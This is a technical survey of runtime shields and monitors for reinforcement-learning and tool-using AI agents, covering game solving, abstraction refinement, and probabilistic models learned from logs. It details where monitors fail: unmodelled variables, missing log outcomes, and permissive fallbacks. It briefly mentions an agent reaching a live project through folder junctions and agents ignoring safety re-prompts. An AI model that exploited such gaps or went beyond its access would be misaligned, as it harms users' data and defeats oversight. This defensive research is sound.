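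The next step combines the two automata into a game. Each state of the game consists of one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment supplies an observation and then the agent acts. The game for the tank has 602 states, counting all failures as one state and all departures from the environment model as another.

Solving the game means finding its *winning region*, the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual method, which works backwards from the failure states. The algorithm marks these as dangerous, then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state, until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time grows only linearly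 with the size of the game.

The shield permits an action if all its possible results are in the winning region. In the tank, this means the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in while none flows out, so from 94 litres the level can reach 100 and violate the property. A monitor that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 94 litres, because the overflow would come three seconds later. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres in the tank, because the tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

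A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace the action if necessary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that both types come from the same solution of the game, so the difference between them is in the engineering.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. They then used two standard learning algorithms to train agents in simulation, with and without the shield. All the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it considerably sooner. In a driving simulation, agents without a shield were still crashing at the end of training, while shielded agents never crashed. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine may surface, and the agent's performance did not change. These experiments show that the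 method is fast and need not hinder learning. They provide less evidence about what happens when the model is poor, since the environments were simulations and, in two tests with a robot on a grid, the model was exact.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its model. Each action it blocks would, in some environment consistent with the model, create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. A better algorithm using the same model could not safely permit more actions, so reducing needless blocks would require a more precise model.

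If the environment departs from the model, for example because 3 litres flowed in during one second, the environment automaton rejects the observation. The game counts this as a win for the agent and moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the agent cannot lose, so the shield permits every action from then on. Their theorem remains true because it covers only environments that fit the model. But for an agent with access to someone's files, unexpected behaviour is a reason to permit less. A later section covers how a monitor can detect departures from the model.

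### Acting on a set of possible states

The same procedure gives a winning region of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) for the sound four-state file model. Delete can lead from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the shield blocks it there. The shield permits delete only in (0, 1), where there is no local copy to delete, so the agent can never free any disk space.

A model that includes the mirroring setting m has a better shield, which blocks delete in (1, 1, 1) and permits it in (1, 1, 0). But a monitor that cannot read m cannot distinguish these two states. To stay sound, it must track every state consistent with its observations and permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

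Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call this set the belief support and build shields on it. After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have produced from a state in the old set and that is consistent with the observation. In the file example, the monitor starts with {(1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1)}, and uploading turns this into {(1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)}. Deleting would then give either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Checking the server afterwards would show which, but by then the file might be gone, so the monitor must block delete.

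The four-state shield gives the same verdict, but a monitor that keeps a set of possible states can change its verdict when it gets more evidence. Suppose the agent creates a scrap file, uploads it, deletes the local copy and checks the server. If the remote copy is still there, mirroring is off, so the set shrinks to {(1, 1, 0)} and the monitor can permit the deletion the user wanted. But if the user might turn mirroring on at any moment, the update rule has to put (1, 1, 1) back into the set at the next step. The test then helps only if nobody can change the setting between the check and the deletion.

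L and R have the same values before and after the scrap-file test, so a verdict based only on their current values could not take the test into account. In *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback*, Majumdar, Ozay and Schmuck (2020) make the general point that when a controller cannot observe the full state, abstract states have to correspond to histories of actions and observations. In their example, six sensors in another tank show only whether the water has reached certain heights. A single set of readings does not determine the exact level, but the sequence of earlier readings and valve settings narrows it down. Their algorithm builds models from such histories and can be stopped at any point to give a sound model, so a builder can try to compute a controller from a rough model and continue refining the model only if that fails.

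Sensor errors need similar care, because a model can wrongly predict success if it represents them as uncertainty about which state the system enters. Reissig and colleagues describe a system whose sensor can confuse two states, b and c. To reach its goal, the controller must take action 1 in b and action 0 in c. If the system is in c while the sensor keeps reporting b, the controller repeats action 1 forever without effect. A model misses this failure if it lets the system land in either b or c but assumes that the controller always reads the state correctly. In that model, the controller reaches its goal.

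The upload tool that reports success before the transfer has finished creates the same problem. Adding "the upload may fail" to the model is not enough if the monitor still treats the tool's report as the true state. Reissig and colleagues solve this by pairing each real state with every reading it can produce and requiring the controller to work for every pair. If mirroring is off and the transfer fails, the real state (1, 0, 0) can produce the reading (1, 1), so the monitor must block delete at that reading until an independent check confirms that the server has the file.

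Knowing the possible states is also not enough. Carr and colleagues compared agents that had a shield with agents that received only the set of possible states as extra input. The agents without a shield still took unsafe actions, because the set summarises the past and doesn't show where an action will lead.

### What the model must get right, and how large it becomes

These shields depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely each one is. Carr and colleagues prove that an over-approximation is enough for a shield that only has to avoid bad states. If the shield must also keep the agent out of dead ends so it can still complete its task, their theorem requires the model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the real system. As with claims about recovery, an extra transition in the model can look like a way to finish the task.

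The number of sets is the main practical obstacle. The eight states of the file example have 255 non-empty subsets. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and the number of subsets of those states has more than 300,000 digits. A monitor needs to store only the current set while it runs, and most sets never arise, but computing the winning region in advance can still take a lot of computation. The method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) handles problems with billions of such sets by looking for a large part of the winning region instead of all of it.

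Another approach is to divide the environment. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute a separate shield for each part and share information about the possible states between them. They report that this kept agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle. Each part has to include every outside state that a single action can reach from within it. If a monitor treated folders as separate parts, each part would have to include whatever its links lead to, such as the live project that Claude Code reached through junctions in a test folder.

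### When no action is left to permit

A shield computed from the game always has at least one action to permit, as long as the system starts in the winning region and the environment fits the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a shield non-blocking and proves that an agent can always comply with it. If the starting state is outside the winning region, no shield exists, and the review in *Communications of the ACM* recommends lowering the safety requirements if possible. A monitor can also run out of permitted actions later, if the system leaves the winning region because the model omitted a behaviour or the monitor misread the state.

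The monitor then needs a fallback. The review suggests either a fixed emergency action, such as landing a drone, or the safest action still available. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which rates actions by their probability of staying safe, uses the second option. When no action is safe enough, its shield permits the safest one, so the agent always has an action to take, but the guarantee doesn't hold for that step.

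For software agents, the obvious emergency action is to stop. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) permits a halt action in every state. A shield that permitted only halting would be safe if the starting state were safe, but the agent could do nothing useful. So the method starts with a permissive shield and forbids one action at a time, each time picking the one whose removal gains the most safety for the least loss of autonomy, until the estimated risk is within a set limit.

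Whether stopping is safe depends on the property. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies monitors that allow or block the calls of an agent that sends emails and moves money. Blocking a transfer can never break a rule that sets a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, and Ray shows that the same is true of every safety property that concerns only the agent's own effects on the outside world. The water tank is different because water flows out whether or not the agent acts, so the tank runs dry if the monitor refuses every request to open the valve. Similarly, halting an agent after it has taken an old database offline but before it has started the new one leaves the service down.

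Irreversible calls also limit which rules the monitor can enforce. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. The monitor cannot take back a payment if no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment instead, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. So no monitor that decides before each call can enforce this rule without interfering with agents that comply.

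A monitor can also cause a deadlock if, after something has gone wrong, it permits only actions that fully restore safety in one step. *SiLR* (2026) considers agents that control power grids, where a fault may overload several lines at once and the repair takes several actions. If the monitor permits only actions that leave the whole grid within its limits, it blocks the first repair, because other lines would still be overloaded. SiLR simulates each proposed action for one step and compares the violations line by line, so it can permit an action that brings the grid closer to safety without fully restoring it. Similarly, in the trash example, a monitor that rejected every action that left any file missing would prevent the agent from restoring two deleted files one at a time.

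A blocked agent usually tries something else. A shield computed from a game checks the next call too, so this does not affect safety, but it does affect whether the agent finishes its task. *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for agents that follow written procedures, therefore combines blocking with advice on how to make progress, which improved performance in its tests. Ray concludes that logs of an agent running without a monitor cannot, in general, be used to determine how safe or useful the agent and the monitor will be together, because they do not record what the agent would have proposed after a block.

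## Refining the model after false alarms, and extending it after surprises

A monitor that uses the sound four-state file model flags every deletion of an uploaded file, and on a laptop with mirroring off all these warnings are false. A builder could add variables until the warnings stop, but each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, adds detail only where a false warning shows that the model needs it. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, set it out as a loop:

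1. Build an over-approximation of the concrete system by existential abstraction.
2. Check the property on this model. If it holds, report "safe" and stop.
3. If it fails, take the counterexample, a path of abstract states that ends in a violation, and replay it on the concrete system.
4. If some concrete run follows the path to its end, report a real violation and stop.
5. If none does, find the abstract state where the replay fails, split it so that this path disappears, and return to step 2.

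The replay in step 3 works with sets of concrete states. The first set contains every concrete initial state that α maps to the first abstract state on the path. Each later set contains every state that the system can reach in one step from the previous set and that α maps to the next abstract state on the path. If one of these sets is empty, no concrete run follows the path, so the counterexample is spurious. The state to split is the last abstract state on the path whose set is not empty. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) calls this the "failure state".

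### Two rounds of refinement on the file example

Suppose mirroring is always off and the agent again calls delete only when a remote copy exists. The only real initial state is then (1, 0, 0). Checking the sound four-state model produces the path (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), in which the agent uploads the file, deletes the local copy and loses both copies.

| Abstract state on the path | Concrete states it stands for | States the replay reaches |
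|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | none |

The replay fails after (1, 1), because on this laptop the deletion leads to (0, 1, 0). The abstract state (1, 1) combines (1, 1, 0), which the laptop can reach and where deletion is harmless, with (1, 1, 1), which the laptop cannot reach and where deletion destroys the file. The split has to separate these two states, which differ only in the mirroring setting, m, so the loop adds m back to the model.

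In the second round, upload can lead from (1, 0) to either (1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1), since (1, 0) still covers both settings. The check therefore finds a new path, (1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 0). This time the replay fails one step earlier, and the loop splits (1, 0) by m as well. The third check finds no violation. The final model has six states, which include the mirroring setting only while a local copy exists. The bisimulation needed the same six states, but the loop reached them without anyone having to work out in advance where the setting matters.

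Other versions of the loop add each new fact to the whole model. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes one that can start with no facts about the state and then adds predicates, which are yes-or-no facts, to rule out the latest false path. Adding m everywhere would remove both false paths in one round, but the model would keep all eight states.

With mirroring on, the replay starts from (1, 0, 1), reaches (1, 1, 1), and then reaches (0, 0, 1). No set is empty, so the loop reports a real loss.

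Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor, whose engineers had already simplified the design by hand to about 10,000 lines of code. Two leading model checkers could not handle the simplified design. The new program left out 144 of its roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. An abstract state usually stands for many concrete states and can be split in many ways. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest states is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their program therefore uses a fast approximate method, which does not always find the smallest adequate model.

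### What a replay requires, and when the loop stops

The replay requires a description of every step the concrete system can take. Clarke and colleagues had one because the processor's code defines its behaviour completely. Nobody has an equivalent description for an agent that uses cloud storage. A warning is false only if the replay fails from all the concrete initial states behind the path. A builder could run the real tools in a test account, but each trial covers only one concrete state, so a trial with mirroring off doesn't show what would happen on a laptop with mirroring on.

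The agent's own choices can also make a path spurious. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) study agents controlled by a neural network, and point out that the tools may allow every step of a path even though the network would never choose one of the actions. An exact check would have to reason about a separate copy of the network for each step, all together. They use a check that takes less computation. They find one concrete run that the tools allow, compute the network's choice in each of its states, and split the model where that choice first differs from the path. This can temporarily dismiss a real violation, but they prove that with finitely many states, repeating the process eventually gives the right answer. A monitor that blocks calls can skip this check, because it has to judge correctly whatever call the agent proposes.

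The original loop always ends for finite systems, because each split makes an abstract state smaller and splitting must stop once every abstract state stands for a single concrete state. The file example allows at most four splits.

With infinitely many states, the loop may never end. Suppose an agent backs up any number of files, each time adding 1 to a count a of local files and a count b of remote files. Later it removes one local and one remote file at a time, subtracting 1 from both counts, until a = 0. The property to check is that b is then also 0, which is true because the counts are always equal. If the loop rules out each false path by adding facts about particular numbers, such as "a = 1" and "b = 1", a longer false path with two files remains, then one with three, and so on. Adding the single fact "a = b" would rule out all of these paths, so whether the loop ends depends on how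 it chooses new facts.

For this reason, *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which concerns software that controls physical machinery, includes a stopping condition. Stopping early preserves soundness because every model in the sequence is an over-approximation. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) has a similar result for probabilities. After every round, its method computes an interval that contains the true probability, so the bounds are valid whenever the run ends.

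More rounds of refinement do not help CEGAR check claims about recovery, such as "the user can always get the file back". Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a controller for an aircraft's landing gear. If the controller loses power in flight while the gear is retracted, it restarts and soon enters a state from which the pilot cannot extend the gear until someone turns the controller off and on again. CEGAR cannot check whether the gear can be extended from every reachable state. Onderka and Ratschan instead use models on which a property can be true, false or unknown, and refine them only while the answer is unknown. They based the example on a bug they had found with this method in a real program.

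### Why refinement cannot find a missing behaviour

If the builder starts with the faulty file model, in which delete always leads from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the check in step 2 finds no violation. The loop reports "safe" in its first round without replaying anything, but on a laptop with mirroring on, delete still loses the file. The loop examines only counterexamples, and a behaviour missing from the model cannot produce one. A "safe" verdict is therefore reliable only if step 1 built an over-approximation, which no later step checks.

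Refinement can do harm when the description of the concrete system is incomplete. Suppose a builder writes the sound four-state model by hand, but the description used for the replay leaves out mirroring. The replay then fails to reproduce the path that loses the file, so the loop removes a correct warning.

A builder who knows exactly what the model leaves out can put it back. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for neural networks that generate a sequence one element at a time. The method prunes unlikely continuations but keeps a record of them. In each round, it ranks the pruned transitions by the probability of reaching the state where they start, multiplied by the probability that was pruned there, and restores the highest-ranked ones. It stops when the remaining pruned probability falls below a target or the budget runs out. This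 is possible because the network assigns a probability to every continuation, whereas a builder who has never heard of mirroring has no record of leaving it out.

### TriCEGAR: logs in place of the concrete system

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the loop to tool-using agents by using logs in place of a description of the concrete system. It follows *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), which presented a monitor that turns an agent's inputs and outputs into events and checks a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour at run time. *AgentGuard* required developers to define the abstract states by hand, whereas *TriCEGAR* derives them from traces, which are records of earlier runs. Each trace is a sequence of concrete states linked by tool calls, and each state lists the values of variables such as numbers, text and yes-or-no facts.

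The method sorts the logged states with a *predicate tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the list of files empty?". The answers for each concrete state determine which leaf of the tree it reaches, and each leaf is an abstract state. The tree therefore serves as the abstraction function α.

To choose the questions, the method assigns each logged state to a class, for example by which tool the agent called next. It measures how mixed a group of states is by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the classes and p is each class's share of the group. If the agent called upload after half of the states and delete after the other half, the entropy is 1, and a question that separates the halves perfectly reduces it to 0. The method picks the question that reduces entropy the most, then repeats this within each resulting group until no question reduces entropy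 enough.

This choice of classes affects safety. If the agent behaves the same way whether mirroring is on or off, a question about mirroring doesn't help predict its next call, so the tree could leave m out even if every log recorded it. Koohestani and colleagues also suggest classing states by whether the rest of the trace leads to a violation. That would favour including m, but only if the logs already recorded some lost files.

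TriCEGAR uses the tree and the logs to build a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each action in each state. It estimates these probabilities by counting. If the agent called delete 200 times in abstract state (1, 1) and 190 of those calls led to (0, 1), the estimate for that transition is 0.95. A transition that appears in no log gets probability zero, so the model treats it as impossible.

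A model checker then computes figures such as the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both assume the most favourable choice of actions. A monitor that guards against bad choices would need the highest probability of failure instead.

If the model violates the property, TriCEGAR searches the logs for a trace that matches the counterexample or could plausibly be extended to match it. If it finds one, it reports a real violation. Otherwise, it treats the counterexample as spurious and splits the abstract states responsible by adding questions to the tree. It stops when the property holds, it finds a real counterexample, no question helps enough, or it reaches a limit on tree size or the number of rounds.

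The word "spurious" therefore has a weaker meaning here. In the original loop, a path is spurious if no concrete run follows it, whereas in TriCEGAR it is spurious if no logged run does. For example, if all the logs come from laptops with mirroring off, they contain no run in which the agent uploads a file, deletes it and loses both copies. The log-based test would dismiss a correct warning about that path, although a replay on a full description of the tools, starting from both mirroring settings, would find the real run (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1). TriCEGAR would not even reach that test, because its model would lack the transition from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the first check would find nothing wrong.

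With continued splitting, the original loop's model becomes more like the concrete system, while TriCEGAR's becomes more like a copy of the logs. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the tree can fit the logs too closely, and they recommend limiting its size and testing it on traces kept aside. They also state that the model over-approximates only the observed behaviour, so a property that holds on the model is guaranteed only for the traces already in the logs. A program could establish the same thing by checking each trace directly. The model adds probabilities estimated from the logs, and the next section covers how far these apply to future runs.

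The structure of the tree also makes some properties hard to check, such as a rule that at least half of an agent's files must have a remote copy. This rule depends on the ratio of two counts, but each question in the tree concerns only one variable. The method never uses the same variable twice on one branch, so a branch can only place a count above or below a single threshold. An abstract state may therefore combine file counts that satisfy the rule with counts that break it, which could lead to false alarms.

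The system can also warn about unusual runs. It sums the log probabilities of the steps so far and, at set points such as every ten steps, compares the sum with those of earlier runs at the same point. A step that appears in no log has probability zero under this formula, so it would set off the warning, but only after it had happened.

TriCEGAR's only version, from January 2026, leaves refinement of the probabilistic model to later work. Such refinement is difficult because a counterexample to a claim such as "the agent loses a file with probability at most 10%" is usually a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than 10%. Suppose two faults each occur in 6% of runs, and the first loses the file only if mirroring is on, the second only if it is off. A model that doesn't track mirroring adds these probabilities to get 12%, but no laptop has a risk above 6%, so the counterexample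 is spurious even though each of its paths can occur on some laptop.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) solves this problem for systems with a full formal description. Its method checks that each path is possible and that enough of the paths are possible from the same starting state. If not, it splits the starting states, which in the example would separate the two mirroring settings. On planning problems with small neural networks, such as stacking blocks that may fall, the method completed the analysis in 16 of 32 cases within limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In the others it gave only partial bounds on the risk, some very wide. TriCEGAR has no formal description to check paths against, so even with this refinement it would depend on what the logs contain.

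### Dynamic shielding: adding behaviour from experience

The opposite loop starts with a model that includes too little behaviour and adds more as the monitor observes it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses this loop when nobody has a model to compute a shield from. While the agent learns by trial and error, a second program learns an automaton of the environment from the same experience, and the method recomputes the shield at regular intervals.

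The program records what the agent did, what the environment did and what resulted. For the water tank described earlier, these are the valve setting, the amounts that flowed in and out, and whether the level was low, safe or high. The program arranges the records in a tree with a separate state for each observed sequence. A shield based on this tree could block only exact repetitions of past mistakes, so the program merges states that appear to behave alike. It does not merge two states if doing so would make the same inputs lead to conflicting results.

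Suppose an agent has lost a file by calling upload and then delete. Another time, it called upload twice and then checked the server several times. If the same checks gave the same results after a single upload, the program can merge the states after one and two uploads. The shield then blocks delete after two uploads, although the agent has never tried that sequence.

The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the records contradict the merge. Early in training there are few records to rule out a merge, so the resulting shield blocks many safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore let two states merge only if the records show them behaving identically over a shared continuation longer than a set minimum. The minimum is high when the agent's training episodes are short and usually falls as they get longer.

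An automaton learned from experience also has gaps where the agent has not yet tried an action. The usual shield computation would block every such action, so the agent could never explore. Waga and colleagues instead send each untried action to an extra state that is treated as safe, so the shield blocks an action only when there is evidence against it.

Waga and colleagues' safety theorem says that the shield prevents every violation if the learned automaton is defined for every input sequence the real environment allows and gives the same result each time. This assumes that the learning has already succeeded. The merging algorithm is certain to succeed once the records include a particular set of sequences, but the shield may keep those sequences out of the records by blocking some actions. Waga and colleagues argue that safety still holds in the limit if the agent eventually tries every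 permitted action and its episodes are long enough to cover all states, but they don't give a number of episodes after which it holds.

Until then, the agent can cause harm in any way the records do not yet cover. In seven simulated environments, with 30 training runs in each, dynamic shielding led to fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than either learning without a shield or an earlier method for unknown environments. Compared with no shield, the number fell by about 77% for a racing car, but only from about 7,000 to 5,600 for a robot that had to cross a grid without touching the walls or another robot. Thousands of mistakes are acceptable in a simulation, but an agent with access to someone's only copies of their files would have to do this learning in a test account.

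Wrong merges can also block useful actions. The grid robots trained with a shield avoided undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without one. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably prevented some exploration that the robots needed. In most of the other environments, shielded agents ended up performing at least as well as the other agents.

The method also assumes that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result. Waga and colleagues removed from their simulations any randomness that the shield could not observe. The assumption fails for files if a monitor cannot read the mirroring setting. The remote copy of a file may survive an upload followed by a deletion on one laptop but not on another, and no automaton of this type can match both records.

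A builder can combine the two loops. Suppose a monitor starts with the faulty file model and the agent loses a file in a test account. Adding the observed step from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and keeping the old one gives the sound four-state model, and refinement can then split its states by m. That split is possible only if someone recorded the mirroring setting, because the loss alone doesn't explain why delete had that effect. The monitor must also recompute every earlier "safe" verdict, because the new transition may lead an approved plan to a violation.

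## Probabilistic models learned from logs

A model that counts outcomes in logs, as TriCEGAR's does, might estimate that deleting an uploaded file destroys it 2% of the time. A monitor can use such estimates to permit small risks, whereas a monitor using a sound model without probabilities has to block every deletion that might lose a file. But the estimates can be wrong. The model may leave out a variable that links one step to the next, small errors may add up over a long run, the logs may lack an outcome that can happen, or the builder may have pruned branches that looked too unlikely to matter. The file example quantifies each of these errors.

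Most models of this type are *Markov* models, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system got there.

### A variable that the model leaves out

Suppose mirroring is on in 2% of runs and stays fixed during each run. In every run the agent uploads ten files and then deletes the local copies one by one, continuing even if it loses a file. The deletions destroy all ten files if mirroring is on and none if it is off. A builder who records only L and R for each file sees 2% of the logged deletions lead from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and enters 0.02 in the model as the probability of that transition.

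The Markov model treats the ten deletions as independent, so it puts the probability of losing at least one file at 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Mirroring is either on or off for a whole run, so the true probability is 2% across all runs and 100% for a user who always mirrors.

This model also underestimates some risks. It puts the probability of losing all ten files at 0.02¹⁰, about one in 10¹⁷, when the true figure is again 2%. After a first loss, it still assigns the next deletion a 2% risk, although the loss is a clear sign that mirroring is on and that the next deletion will destroy another file. The model does correctly predict the average loss of 0.2 files per run.

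Longer logs would only make the 2% more precise. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that merging states with different behaviour also undermines the usual calculations of how much data a model needs, because they assume independent samples and merging can make the samples dependent. In the file example, all ten deletions in a run share one mirroring setting, so 1,000 deletions from 100 runs give only 100 observations of that setting.

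Starre and colleagues restore the guarantee with a statistical inequality that lets each sample depend on earlier ones. The estimates from the counts then approach an average over the merged states, weighted by how often the logged runs visited each one. If the logs come from laptops where mirroring is rare, and a company that turns mirroring on for everyone later installs the monitor, the average is wrong from the first deletion. Their guarantee of good performance also weakens as the merged states become less alike. In the file example, the merged states are about as different as they can be, since a deletion leads to (0, 1) with probability 1 from (1, 1, 0) and with probability 0 from (1, 1, 1).

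### Errors that grow with the number of steps

Suppose the model includes every variable that matters and only its probabilities are slightly off. A standard measure of the error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If the model is within ε of the real system at every step from every state, it is within Tε after T steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states the bound as the smaller of Tε and 1, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

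The builder can apply this to the loss of a file at any time during a run by making the lost state permanent. A run then ends in that state if and only if it lost the file at some point. If the model's error is at most 1% per step, its estimated probability of losing the file during a ten-step plan is wrong by at most ten percentage points.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a smaller bound by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap remains after each step, so after T steps the distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For an error of 1% per step, this gives 9.6% after ten steps and 63.4% after a hundred, compared with 10% and 100% from the simpler bound.

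Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound is possible without further information, using a pair of two-state systems that reach the bound exactly. In a version of this pair with files, the file always survives in the model, but the real system has a 1% chance of losing it at each step. After a hundred steps, the real risk of loss is 63.4%, while the model's estimate is still zero.

As the number of steps grows, the bound approaches 100% for any fixed error per step, so it gives no assurance for runs of unlimited length. Partly for this reason, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, limited their guarantees to the next few steps. They learned from observation how opponents move, then computed the risk of each action over ten steps. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, the shield raised the share of games won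 during training from 4% to 84% on a small map with one ghost. With more ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The share rose only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts, and with four the player won no games with or without the shield.

### Outcomes missing from the logs

TriCEGAR assigns a probability of zero to any outcome that never appears in the logs, but a log without failures supports only an upper bound on the failure rate. If an action fails with probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 samples and a failure rate of 9.5%, this chance is 5%, so 30 samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 samples without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

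The samples also have to be independent. If the 30 deletions came from only three laptops, the logs contain only three observations of the mirroring setting. At the same confidence level, mirroring could then be on for as many as 63% of laptops.

*Laplace smoothing*, a common way to avoid estimates of zero, adds one to the count of every possible outcome before computing the shares. If a deletion has two possible outcomes and 30 deletions have caused no loss, the estimated probability of a loss is 1/32, or 3.1%. This estimate is more cautious than zero, but it is not an upper limit, since the data are also consistent with a rate three times as high. Smoothing also requires someone to list the possible outcomes in advance.

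### Branches that the builder removes

Dropping unlikely branches from a model generally invalidates the guarantee, as an earlier section explained. In a probabilistic model, the builder can remedy this if they know the total probability of the dropped branches.

The sound way to drop branches is to send their probability to an extra failure state that counts as a violation. Every run that would have taken a dropped branch then counts as a failure, whatever would really have happened, and the other runs keep their probabilities, so the computed risk can be too high but never too low. Rescaling the remaining branches to add up to 1 is a mistake, and in the file example it brings back the original faulty model.

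The size of the overestimate depends on the length of the run. If the builder drops branches with a total probability of at most 0.1% at each step, the probability of taking a dropped branch within 50 steps is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. That could use up almost all of a 5% risk limit, leaving little room for real dangers. Over 500 steps, the same pruning could add up to 39 percentage points to the risk estimate.

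A builder can add a margin to the computed risk to allow for estimation error, unseen outcomes and pruning. But the builder cannot estimate a margin for a missing variable from the logs, because the logs do not record that variable.

### ProbGuard

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents a monitor for agents built around a learned Markov model. The monitor, renamed ProbGuard in a 2026 revision, starts from a safety rule, such as that a household robot must never be away from the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The rule in this example gives three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. Their values together form the abstract state.

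The builder runs the agent many times, turns each trace into a sequence of abstract states, and counts how often each state follows another, with Laplace smoothing. The result is a *Markov chain*, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state, without separate probabilities for each action. While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the probability that the rule will continue to hold from the current abstract state. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

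In an example from the 2025 version, the unsafe state is a metal fork in a running microwave. At the start of the task, the chain gives a 4% chance of reaching it, below the example's limit of 5%. Once the fork is inside the microwave, the chance rises to 34%, so the monitor intervenes before the robot turns the microwave on.

Because the chain does not include actions, it cannot distinguish a proposed deletion from a proposed upload in the same state. It averages over what the agent did next in the traces. It also describes the agent together with its tools, so a new language model or system prompt could change the probabilities even if every tool stayed the same. ProbGuard learns the chain from traces collected before deployment and does not update it afterwards.

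Taking the predicates from the rule carries a different risk. The rule L + R ≥ 1 mentions only L and R, so a builder would leave out the mirroring setting, which the cone of influence test would have kept. ProbGuard also gives zero probability to any transition that is not on a hand-written list of valid ones. Someone who did not know about mirroring could easily leave off that list a deletion that removes both copies.

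Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. They tried two responses to a predicted danger. One stops the agent. The other re-prompts it with an alert that gives the rule, the current state and the transition that led to the warning, and lets the agent decide what to do.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
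|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49. At least 87% of the runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. Re-prompting seems a better tradeoff, since it reduced unsafe runs by 27 points and completed tasks by only 12. But the agent can ignore a re-prompt, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

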